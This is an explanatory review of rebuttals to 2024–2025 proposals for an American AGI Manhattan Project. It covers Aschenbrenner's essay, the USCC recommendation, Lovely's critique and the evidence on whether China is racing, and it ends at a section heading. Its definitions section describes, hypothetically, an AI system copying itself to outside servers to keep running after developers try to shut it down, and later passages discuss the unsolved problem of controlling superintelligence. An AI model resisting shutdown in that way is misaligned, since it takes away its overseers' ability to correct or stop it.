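# Rebuttals to calls for an American AGI Manhattan Project, 2024–2025

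## The case for an AGI Manhattan Project, as made in 2024

An AGI Manhattan Project is a proposed crash programme in which the US government would fund and prioritise building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something stronger, before China does. The name comes from the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such a programme, people in Silicon Valley's AI circles had discussed the idea for years before it reached the mainstream in June 2024. It did so through a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme of this kind. Rebuttals over the next year mostly disputed steps in the argument that Aschenbrenner had already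 spelled out.

### Basic terms

AGI means AI that is as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. A single AGI system could draft a merger contract and debug an operating system as well as the people who now do those jobs. Some writers use a narrower definition. Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) requires only that the technology complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The gap between it and a leading physicist would be roughly like the gap between the physicist and a schoolchild.

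A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to override every rival's military power, including nuclear deterrents. A state would have one if it could find and disable all of an enemy's missile submarines before any fired. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 wrote of a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an edge sufficient for "complete world domination", as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts.

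Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they can no longer correct or stop. For example, a model might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its developers try to switch it off.

### The original project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to the end of 1946. It cost about $2 billion, or around $30 billion in today's money, and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Aschenbrenner notes in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay, that it was kept secret from Congress and even the Vice President.

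Aschenbrenner dwells more on how slowly the Manhattan Project began. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible. The government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but Enrico Fermi waited months for 6,000 dollars to support his experiments. When the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was coming, the American committee ignored the report for months, and Washington did not launch a full-scale effort until December. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course, with a few people seeing the danger early and the government acting late and all at once. His other example is March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from near indifference about Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income.

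Like the Manhattan Project, the AI proposals involve wartime urgency, a foreign rival, state direction and a good deal of secrecy. Aschenbrenner, however, wants Congress to know about the programme this time, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. He would leave far more of the work with private companies than the Army did, and calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. The original project cost less than the B-29 bomber programme, while he expects Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power.

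### Aschenbrenner's argument

At OpenAI Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, whose task was to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June of that year. He meant it, Fortune (2025) reported, as the AI era's counterpart to the "Long Telegram", the message in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert the American elite to the Soviet threat. The case for a state project runs through several chapters and comes down to five premises:

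1. AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and superintelligence perhaps less than a year after it.
2. Superintelligence will decide military power.
3. China will compete, and will steal what it cannot build.
4. Private companies cannot secure the technology against a hostile state.
5. The US government must therefore run a project that keeps a lead over China, and must be ready to spend part of the lead on safety.

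**From AGI to superintelligence.** The speed of this step depends on AI systems doing AI research with little human involvement, so that each advance speeds up the next. Aschenbrenner calls this an intelligence explosion, a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965; later participants in the dispute call it intelligence recursion. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred a leading laboratory employed in 2024. Better algorithms had been raising the efficiency of AI training by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Ten years at that rate would bring a 100,000-fold gain. Aschenbrenner thinks the automated researchers could make those ten years of progress in one, a gain about as large as the one from GPT-2, OpenAI's language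 model of 2019, to GPT-4 in 2023.

So he needs research to go only ten times faster, even with something like a million times more labour, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the automated ones would have no more of it than their human predecessors. He argues that they would get ten times as much out of the same machines by making fewer bugs, testing ideas at small scale and predicting which experiments were worth running. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job might prove hard to automate, which would delay superintelligence by a couple of years, to the end of the decade. The best counterargument he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academics working on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if extra research effort is so powerful. Kannegieter, writing in the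 online journal Lawfare two months after the essay appeared, disputed the starting date instead, listing obstacles to AGI by 2027.

**Military power.** The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead is worth in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner then supposes that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence would then give as great an advantage as the coalition had, and if AI rapidly improved itself, a lead of months might be enough.

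Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and China does, so the comparison cannot by itself show that a technological lead would be decisive between great powers. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem and answers it with conjecture. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missile forces behind enemy lines, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. None of these systems exists in the form he needs. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow it down, but he still thinks it "seems likely" that the advantage would hold even against a nuclear deterrent.

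Aschenbrenner granted that in 2024 China was behind. Its best models matched at most the second tier of American ones, and American companies had bet far more on building ever larger models. He worried about what would happen once the Chinese leadership took AGI seriously. China could already manufacture chips at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100 processor. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse value for money than an equivalent Nvidia chip, a handicap that a determined state could pay to overcome. For the very largest data centres he expected electricity to be scarcer than chips, and in the previous decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. America's remaining edge was in algorithms, which he thought might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, unless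 spies stole them.

These figures bear on whether China could compete. Aschenbrenner's forecast that it would is a working assumption, and he concedes that the Chinese government might prove incompetent or stifle AI out of fear for its own rule. The commission's critics pressed hardest on this point a few months later.

**Security.** A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worried at least as much about the theft of algorithmic secrets as about the theft of weights. These secrets are the technical insights behind the next generation of systems, and a person could pass some of them on in an hour's conversation. He predicted that without a change of course, key breakthroughs would reach the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. As evidence of weak security at the companies,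 he cited Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of them, which had rated itself 0 on its own published scale of 0 to 4. On that scale, level 3 would be needed against a state like North Korea and level 4 against the most capable governments.

Companies that had been careless might still improve, and Aschenbrenner relies on one unnamed security expert's estimate to argue that they could not improve enough. The expert thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made that its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the probability down to single digits. The measures Aschenbrenner lists do require powers that companies lack. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring, and give up some of their freedom to leave their jobs. Data centres would be guarded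 like military bases. However, a government could provide all of this without directing the research, so the security argument alone supports something less than a national project.

Aschenbrenner also has a separate argument for state control, based on who should hold the power. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in existence, a company that builds it controls something like a nuclear arsenal, and he finds it absurd to leave that to a chief executive or a non-profit board. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for two centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

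He does not think this requires literal nationalisation. The companies, the big cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, or the Pentagon might deal with the companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The firms would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge their efforts. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, as in the secret Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb. Once the immediate danger had passed, companies would be free to develop civilian uses.

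Aschenbrenner thinks safety is a reason to build a large lead in the race rather than to avoid it. He calls controlling systems much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and expects the solution to take time in the middle of intelligence recursion, when time would be scarcest. With a two-year lead, the United States could use some of it for safety, for instance by stopping for six months or devoting a large share of its computing power to safety research. With a two-month lead it could do neither, and would rush ahead for fear that China was doing the same. Competing private companies face similar pressure on a smaller scale, which he gives as another reason to merge them.

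Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty as "fanciful". He argues that the arms-control agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain the upper hand by cheating and building more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, either side could win everything by secretly starting a crash programme, and both would know it. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. China would give up its own superintelligence projects in return for a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits. He also expects strong incentives to strike first and mentions last-ditch attempts to sabotage the Western effort, but he does not explain why a rival facing permanent subordination would wait for the offer.

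Twice in the chapter on the project he insists that his main claim is a prediction that the government will step in, whatever anyone wants. He also writes that "earlier seems better" and that a government project is the only sane option, so the essay is advocacy too. He admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent, and says that hardly anyone has thought about how to organise one.

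### Milder and narrower versions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a gentler plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under what he called an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This lead would give the coalition "robust military superiority". The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei's plan does not include a secret site or a merger of companies under state command, but it still involves racing for a lead, so objections to the race or the lead apply to him as much as to Aschenbrenner.

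Donald Trump's allies were also using the phrase "Manhattan Project", but with a different meaning. In July 2024 The Washington Post, in *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024), described a draft executive order that would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The Post's account does not mention AGI. Under a section headed "Make America First in AI", the order would also have started an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. According to an anonymous source, employees of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. The institute replied that the document was not its official position, and the Trump campaign pointed to an old statement that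 only Trump or his authorised staff could announce policy. The draft shows that the label had political appeal before the election, but it is poor evidence that anyone close to Trump had adopted Aschenbrenner's plan.

### First replies

Some early readers accepted Aschenbrenner's account of the technology but rejected the conclusions he drew from it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it believable that investment would produce AGI and that AGI would be essential to military competition, but doubted that the national security state would therefore take over the research.

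Gideon Futerman, posting as Deogin, made a more basic objection on the same forum on 15 July 2024. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) denied that the essay was descriptive and called it "performative", because telling officials that a race for survival has begun makes such a race more likely. Futerman relied on the work of Nathan Sears, who had studied why governments in the twentieth century repeatedly failed to eliminate threats to human existence. Sears concluded that governments kept favoring a story about defending the nation, which stressed military force and deterrence, over a story about protecting humanity as a whole. Futerman urged AI safety researchers to use what influence they had to promote the second story. He faulted Aschenbrenner for giving too little thought to a moratorium or to international collaboration, and warned that treating AI as a matter of national survival raised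 the risk of war, including nuclear war.

The objection that these predictions are self-fulfilling is strong against the claim that a state project is inevitable. It is weaker against the claim about military power, because a prediction can help start a race and still be right about what the winner would gain. Futerman later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper that takes the stakes as given and argues that racing defeats its own purpose.

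Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, replied to Amodei within days. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he argued that a Western race for the lead "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called this one a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either builds AGI, because he expected researchers to build it before they learn how to control it. Aschenbrenner agrees that the control problem is unsolved, but he and Tegmark disagree about whether a lead would give enough time to solve it. Tegmark argues that trying to gain the lead uses up that time. He recommended that governments forgo the race and pursue "tool AI", systems that people can control and use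 for particular purposes.

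## November 2024: the commission's recommendation and the dispute over whether China is racing

Aschenbrenner's essay and the first replies to it circulated mainly among people who already followed AI closely. On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in its annual report to Congress. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, published a rebuttal the same day, arguing that the commission had called for a race against China without showing that China was racing to build AGI.

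Congress created the commission in 2000. USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) repeats its mandate to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on what economic ties with China mean for American security. The commission cannot make law or launch a programme itself. In *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the commission as generally hardline and observed that its recommendations often come to nothing. The firm added that the incoming Trump administration might take up some of them.

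In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) reported that the commissioners had approved the report unanimously and voted to highlight 10 of its 32 recommendations as particularly important. She spoke about competition in semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and about export controls and investment reviews, but did not mention AGI.

### The text of the recommendation

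The AGI programme comes first in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" whose purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" AGI. They proposed two specific steps:

- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding, with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and others.
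- Congress would direct the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project received national priority.

Congress grants much federal money one year at a time, but a data centre takes longer than that to build and pay for. A company would therefore hesitate to build one on the basis of a contract that might lapse with the budget. Multiyear authority removes part of that risk.

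The proposal fills less than a page. The commissioners named no budget, lead agency or deadline, and did not mention a secure site or a merger of companies. Their outline is closest to the looser arrangement Aschenbrenner had considered, in which the Pentagon would deal with AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Lovely and others called this the commission's top recommendation. It is first on the list, but the list follows the order of the report's chapters, and the technology chapter is the first with any recommendations. Its position alone therefore does not show that the commissioners ranked the programme above the other 31 recommendations. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) also follows chapter order, and its first item is an agency for export controls and sanctions.

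The definition of AGI has a flaw that anyone running the programme would notice. The commissioners describe systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and then add that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that did accounting as well as a good accountant and physics as well as a good physicist would pass the first test. To pass the second, it would have to outdo every accountant and every physicist alive, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence. Congress could not tell from this text when the programme had succeeded. (The trade outlet MeriTalk quoted the second phrase with "usurp" in place of "surpass".)

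### How a DX rating works

The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which draws its authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The system lets the government give an industrial order priority, and the supplier must then fill it ahead of less urgent ones. Subpart 11.6 of the federal procurement rules provides for two priority levels. DO orders go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders go ahead of both.

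Suppose a factory making electrical transformers has orders from a supermarket chain, an air base (rated DO) and a government AI project (rated DX). If it cannot finish all three on time, it must supply the AI project first, then the air base, then the supermarkets, even if the supermarkets ordered months earlier. The priority also passes down the supply chain, so the factory's steel and copper suppliers must put its orders for the AI project's materials first.

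DO ratings are routine. The Department of Defense attaches them to the vast majority of its contracts (Department of Defense, 2022), and *DPAS for the Contractor*, a guide from the Pentagon's contract management agency, puts the number of rated orders at about 300,000 a year. DX ratings need approval at the top of the department. The Navy's procurement rules, in *Subpart 5211.6*, reserve them for programmes such as missile defence, the presidential helicopters and the submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles. The commission was asking for AI hardware to receive DX ratings too.

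The rating would move the project's orders up the queue, but Congress would have to fund them separately. MeriTalk was therefore wrong to describe the rating as a source of top funding. Nor would it guarantee the project first place, because all DX orders rank equally. If the Secretary gave the rating to everything in the "AI ecosystem", switchgear for a data centre would have the same priority as parts for a missile submarine. The more widely the Secretary granted DX ratings, the less advantage each would give.

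Chips pose a further difficulty, because American law cannot require a factory in Taiwan to prioritise American orders. The USCC's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), notes that American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the most advanced chips but that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. A DX rating would help more with what data centres need from American suppliers, such as electrical equipment.

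### What the list left out about AI safety

None of the 32 recommendations concerns the safety of AI, though the commissioners did address safety in recommendations on consumer products, medical devices and ships' tracking systems. They also asked for rules that would let commercial space companies innovate as fast as possible "while maintaining safety as a top priority", but attached no such condition to AGI.

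The technology chapter briefly discusses AI safety as a matter of diplomacy. China attended the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, agreed the same month to hold talks with the United States on AI risk, backed an American resolution at the United Nations in March 2024, and sent officials to a closed meeting in Geneva that May. The commissioners judged this engagement superficial because China had shown little willingness to limit military uses of AI. It had not supported an American-led declaration on responsible military AI or publicly answered an American call to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

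The chapter also covers some dangers of AI in war, including hasty decisions in a crisis and enemies corrupting training data, but not loss of control over the AI itself. Aschenbrenner, whose label the commission adopted, had strongly favored the race but treated control as a serious unsolved problem, and he had wanted a large lead partly to allow time to solve it.

### The commissioners' defence

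Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal to Reuters on the day of its release. According to Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, he said that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. He also said that "China is racing towards AGI", a claim Lovely later attacked. Helberg called energy a significant bottleneck for training large models and suggested that faster permits for data centres, a much smaller measure than a Manhattan Project, might be one form of public-private partnership.

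In February 2025 two other commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, answered questions from Axios. Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said that the programme would work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had relied on contracts with industry. Industry did much of the work on the bomb under the Army's direction, but Kuiken did not say who would direct an AGI programme.

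Axios asked how the commissioners had weighed the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" which people would have to discuss. His answer addressed the worry about China, but not the worry that neither Washington nor Beijing could control such a system if it built one. Max Tegmark had made this objection about control to Dario Amodei a few weeks before the commission reported. Schriver said that the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation in this field, and that complacency in the face of a Chinese surge would concern him more.

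Kuiken's main argument did not depend on proof of a Chinese programme. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for American intelligence to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This argument for a programme as insurance has some force, because intelligence agencies do miss things and a late start on AGI might be hard to make up. But the same reasoning would support a crash programme in any technology where a Chinese breakthrough would harm the United States, and no discovery about China could count against it. It also assumes that the programme's own risks are small compared with the danger. Critics who think a crash programme would provoke China or weaken control of the technology reject that assumption, so for them the evidence about China matters a great deal.

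Helberg defended the recommendation with a factual claim about China, while Kuiken argued for acting without knowing the facts.

### Lovely's rebuttal

Lovely's article, *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), challenged Helberg's claim. Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report looking for evidence of a Chinese effort to build AGI and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending an American effort. He did not claim to know that China was not racing, but asked why the report left out solid evidence if the commission had any.

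The technology chapter bears him out on this. Its section on AI runs to about 26 pages and covers chips, computing power, models, data, skilled workers, censorship and the Chinese military. The term AGI never occurs in it, nor in the closing pages on what the competition means for the United States. The commissioners did not lack chances to gather evidence. Helberg had co-chaired the February 2024 hearing on which the chapter draws, and one of the witnesses, in CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testified about Chinese AI investment and the institutions behind it. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.)

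In their other recommendations, the commissioners asked for intelligence studies of Chinese purchases of Iranian oil and of signs that China was preparing for war, and for a classified Pentagon report on Chinese military communications, but they did not ask anyone to find out whether China had an AGI programme. Lovely did not mention this second gap.

Lovely then turned to official Chinese statements. The best known is the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017, which the commission also cites and which aims to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Lovely pointed out that the plan's target for the Chinese AI industry in 2030 was one trillion yuan, which he put at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. He also cited a market forecast of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. At the commission's exchange rate of 7.25 yuan to the dollar, the target is about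 $138 billion. Either figure looks like ordinary industrial growth, since a government that expected AGI by 2030 would presumably have expected it to bring in far more money.

He also cited a July 2024 Communist Party document that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Days before the report came out, Xi Jinping had met President Biden in Lima and called for more cooperation, mentioning AI as a global challenge. Lovely warned readers to treat such statements with caution, since leaders have reasons to sound cooperative.

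Lovely also listed technical mistakes in the report, which he took as a sign that its authors were out of their depth.

| Lovely's criticism | What USCC printed |
|---|---|
| The authors refer several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. | The name appears once in the AI section. ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-3.5 when it launched. |
| They confuse ChatGPT, a product, with the models that power it. | They do write of "U.S. models like ChatGPT". The slip was common at the time, and a footnote repeats a claim by the Chinese company Baidu that mixes the two in the same way. |
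| They call OpenAI "a closed model". | They do. OpenAI is a company. |
| They write that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text". | They do. Nine pages later a footnote gives a sound definition: algorithms that can create new content. |
| Their definition of AGI sets two different standards. | It does. |

Lovely made his own mistake when he wrote that the whole report has 344 endnotes, since the technology chapter alone has more than 620. But the references do not help the commission on the disputed point, because none of them supports a sentence about AGI.

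One reader agreed that the pushback mattered but thought parts of the article were weak. The reader argued that someone can muddle the names of AI products and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. The reader added that a public plan from 2017 was weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately thought in 2024, because almost everyone had changed their minds about AI since then. Lovely answered that a commission asking for a militarised race should have had its draft read by at least one person who knew that ChatGPT-3 did not exist. He also thought the commission's failure to find evidence that China was racing was fairly convincing evidence that it was not.

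The commission's mistakes, other than the definition, are minor because correcting them would not change its case. How much the missing evidence of a Chinese AGI programme proves depends on how hard the commission looked for it. The commission had hearings to draw on and staff who read Chinese, so the absence carries some weight. But the chapter surveys four technologies, and nothing in it suggests that anyone looked for an AGI programme in particular.

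Helberg's sentence could mean that Chinese developers are close behind American ones, that Chinese companies want to build AGI, or that the Chinese state is running a crash programme to build it first. People on both sides often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others. Only the third would match what the commission wanted Washington to do.

### Is China close behind?

In November 2024 the commission itself thought the United States was ahead in most of what AI requires. It cited one estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Huawei claimed that its Ascend 910B chip reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 when training language models, but the commission also cited production delays and experts who thought many of the chips came out faulty. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67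 percent of the world cloud computing market, against about 8 percent for the three largest Chinese providers.

The gap in the models was narrower, and estimates of it varied. In February 2024, engineers and executives told the New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind. Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, said in April that the lag was at least two years. By June, some analysts thought that two Chinese models, from Baidu and Zhipu AI, had matched GPT-4 on some measures, though GPT-4 was by then more than a year old. The commission warned that the comparison would change because American companies would soon release better models.

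China's share of top AI researchers was also growing. In 2019, 65 percent of the top 2 percent of AI researchers worked in the United States and fewer than 3 percent in China. By 2022 the figures were 57 and 12 percent.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. Axios asked the two commissioners whether this had increased their sense of urgency. Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to expect such surprises, and Schriver thought the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. R1 was good evidence that China was no longer a year or two behind, as people had estimated in early 2024, at least on some kinds of task.

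China's position close behind the United States was much weaker evidence of a race for AGI, because a country can keep up by building on the leader's work. USCC reported that Chinese companies were building on open American models, which anyone can download and adapt, and a dozen engineers and researchers at Chinese firms told reporters that open-source technology was a key reason for their fast progress. A follower learns which methods work from the leader's published results and avoids many of the leader's failed experiments. Being close behind therefore does not show how much a company has spent, what it wants to build, or whether its government has ordered it to hurry.

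### Do Chinese companies want AGI?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that AGI was the company's goal and that its main problem was getting advanced chips rather than money. The commission could have used such statements to support part of Helberg's claim, but its chapter contains none.

Other Chinese executives sounded more interested in customers. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and the next month Robin Li, the head of Baidu, complained that there were too many. He thought they wasted computing power and questioned how many had led to useful applications.

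Most Chinese AI companies would have struggled to compete at the front of a race anyway. Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, two analysts of Chinese technology whom the commission quoted, judged that the huge stocks of advanced chips that OpenAI, Google and Meta were assembling were "largely out of reach" for Chinese platforms and start-ups. American export controls were part of the reason. Some companies got around them by renting time on restricted chips through cloud services abroad, which the commission regarded as a serious gap in the controls.

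DeepSeek's ambition to build AGI was weak evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced the same goal years earlier, yet in 2024 the United States still had no state AGI programme, which is why the commission was asking for one.

Company ambitions could still become state policy, because a government would find it easier to start a crash programme with firms that already had the people and the aim. Chinese regulators also have considerable power over these companies. They review AI services before release, and companies have to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, along with thousands more that it should refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These rules also show that the state was willing to slow the companies down for the sake of political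 control, which would be unusual in an all-out race.

### Is the Chinese state running a crash programme?

The Chinese government has run such programmes before. The commission recalls Project 596, which produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964, and the large national research programmes begun in 1986 and 1997. The state also plays a larger role in technology than official research budgets show. By a 2023 estimate that the commission cites, about 60 percent of the funding for Chinese science and technology came from sources linked to the government, once tax breaks and off-budget spending were included. So China could probably mount an AGI project if its leaders wanted one.

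Most of the spending the commission could document went to things that many kinds of AI need. According to its sources, state-led investment in semiconductors had totalled more than $150 billion since 2014, and a new fund raised another $47.5 billion in 2024. A project to build data centres in the energy-rich western provinces had received about $6.2 billion from the government and at least $28.4 billion from others by June 2024. Officials also wanted to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. All of this would help an AGI project, but it would also help banks, hospitals and car factories, so it does not show what Beijing is aiming at.

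The Manhattan Project brought scientists, materials and money together under a single command. In China in 2024, by contrast, dozens of companies trained competing models, and at least 16 local governments gave firms vouchers for time on state-run data centres that pooled scarce advanced chips. CSET researchers found that most of the investment funds through which Beijing steers capital had fallen short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. Xi had brought science policy closer to the Party, for example by setting up a central commission on science and technology in 2023, but the US commission did not report that this body had taken charge of AGI.

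China's official plans have mostly emphasised using AI throughout the economy. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to develop digital industry and modernise traditional industries. The State Council issued a detailed plan for it in August 2025. Its main targets are for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government could meet these targets with systems well short of AGI, and one secretly racing to build a decisive weapon would gain little from sharing its best technology with factories across the country.

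The commission's staff have since shifted some of their attention to the same subject. In March 2026 a research group at the commission published *Two Loops*, on China's open AI models and manufacturing. The researchers argue that open models need less computing power to put to use, so Chinese firms can gather industrial data at scale without the most advanced chips. Even successful controls on the computing power used for training might therefore fail to stop China from building an advantage in its physical economy. The paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and does not rule out an AGI programme. But it describes a rivalry over whose factories make the best use of AI, which a Manhattan Project for AGI would do little to win.

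The commission had most reason for alarm about military uses. It described Chinese interest in AI for drones, targeting, intelligence and propaganda, but its hard data were old and partial. A CSET study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020 found 119 directly related to AI, the largest share of them for autonomous vehicles. The contracts all predate ChatGPT, and the commission cautioned against reading too much into the study. They are evidence that the army was buying AI for particular jobs, but are not evidence that it was pursuing a general intelligence that would override other countries' nuclear forces.

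The biggest weakness in the argument that China is not racing is its reliance on public sources. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and a Chinese equivalent would be too. The commissioners knew that China was becoming less open. In another recommendation, they asked for a permanent archive of Chinese websites because officials were increasingly removing material from them. The absence of a visible programme therefore makes one less likely but does not rule it out. A hidden programme would still need thousands of scarce chips and many of the country's best researchers, which would be harder to conceal than documents.

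Public evidence showed that China was close behind the United States in AI models, that some Chinese companies wanted to build AGI, and that the government was investing heavily in AI as an industry. The commission presented no evidence of a state crash programme for AGI, and the later evidence from DeepSeek and the AI+ plan did not show one either.

### The missile gap

Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Their warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. Lovely noted that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had spoken at a Washington think tank the week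 before about a "compute gap" with China.

The missile gap comparison best fits the claim about a Chinese state programme. In both cases officials described a rival's effort without producing the evidence, and people who stood to gain from more spending repeated the description. The comparison fits the state of the technology less well, because the Soviet Union had very few missiles, while DeepSeek's models were real and anyone could test them. Intelligence eventually settled the missile gap question but has not yet settled whether China has such a programme, so the comparison shows that such alarms can be false, not that this one is.

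Lovely's deeper worry, which Futerman had also raised about Aschenbrenner's essay, was that talk of a race could start one. No one had shown that China had decided to race, but an American commission had now publicly proposed racing it, with a programme named after the project that built the atomic bomb. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, similarly argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the rhetoric of an AI race went beyond the evidence about China. If Lovely is right, the programme that Kuiken defended as a precaution would make a Chinese one more likely.

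## December 2024 to January 2025: the argument that racing defeats its own purpose

Garrison Lovely had challenged the commission on a question of fact, whether China was racing to build AGI. Within weeks, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) offered an argument that does not depend on the answer. They granted race advocates' main beliefs about superintelligence and concluded that anyone who holds those beliefs has strong reasons not to race. Corin Katzke worked at Convergence Analysis, an AI research organisation, and Gideon Futerman was the Oxford researcher who had criticised Aschenbrenner's essay that summer. The paper is dated December 2024 and circulated from January 2025. That April they adapted it for the commentary website AI Frontiers as *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025).

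They call their method an internal critique. It derives the dangers of racing from the advocates' own claim that superintelligence would be decisive, so an advocate cannot answer it by repeating that claim. The argument is much weaker against someone who wants a national AI programme for economic growth, or who expects a lead in AI to be useful but not decisive.

### What an advocate of racing has to assume

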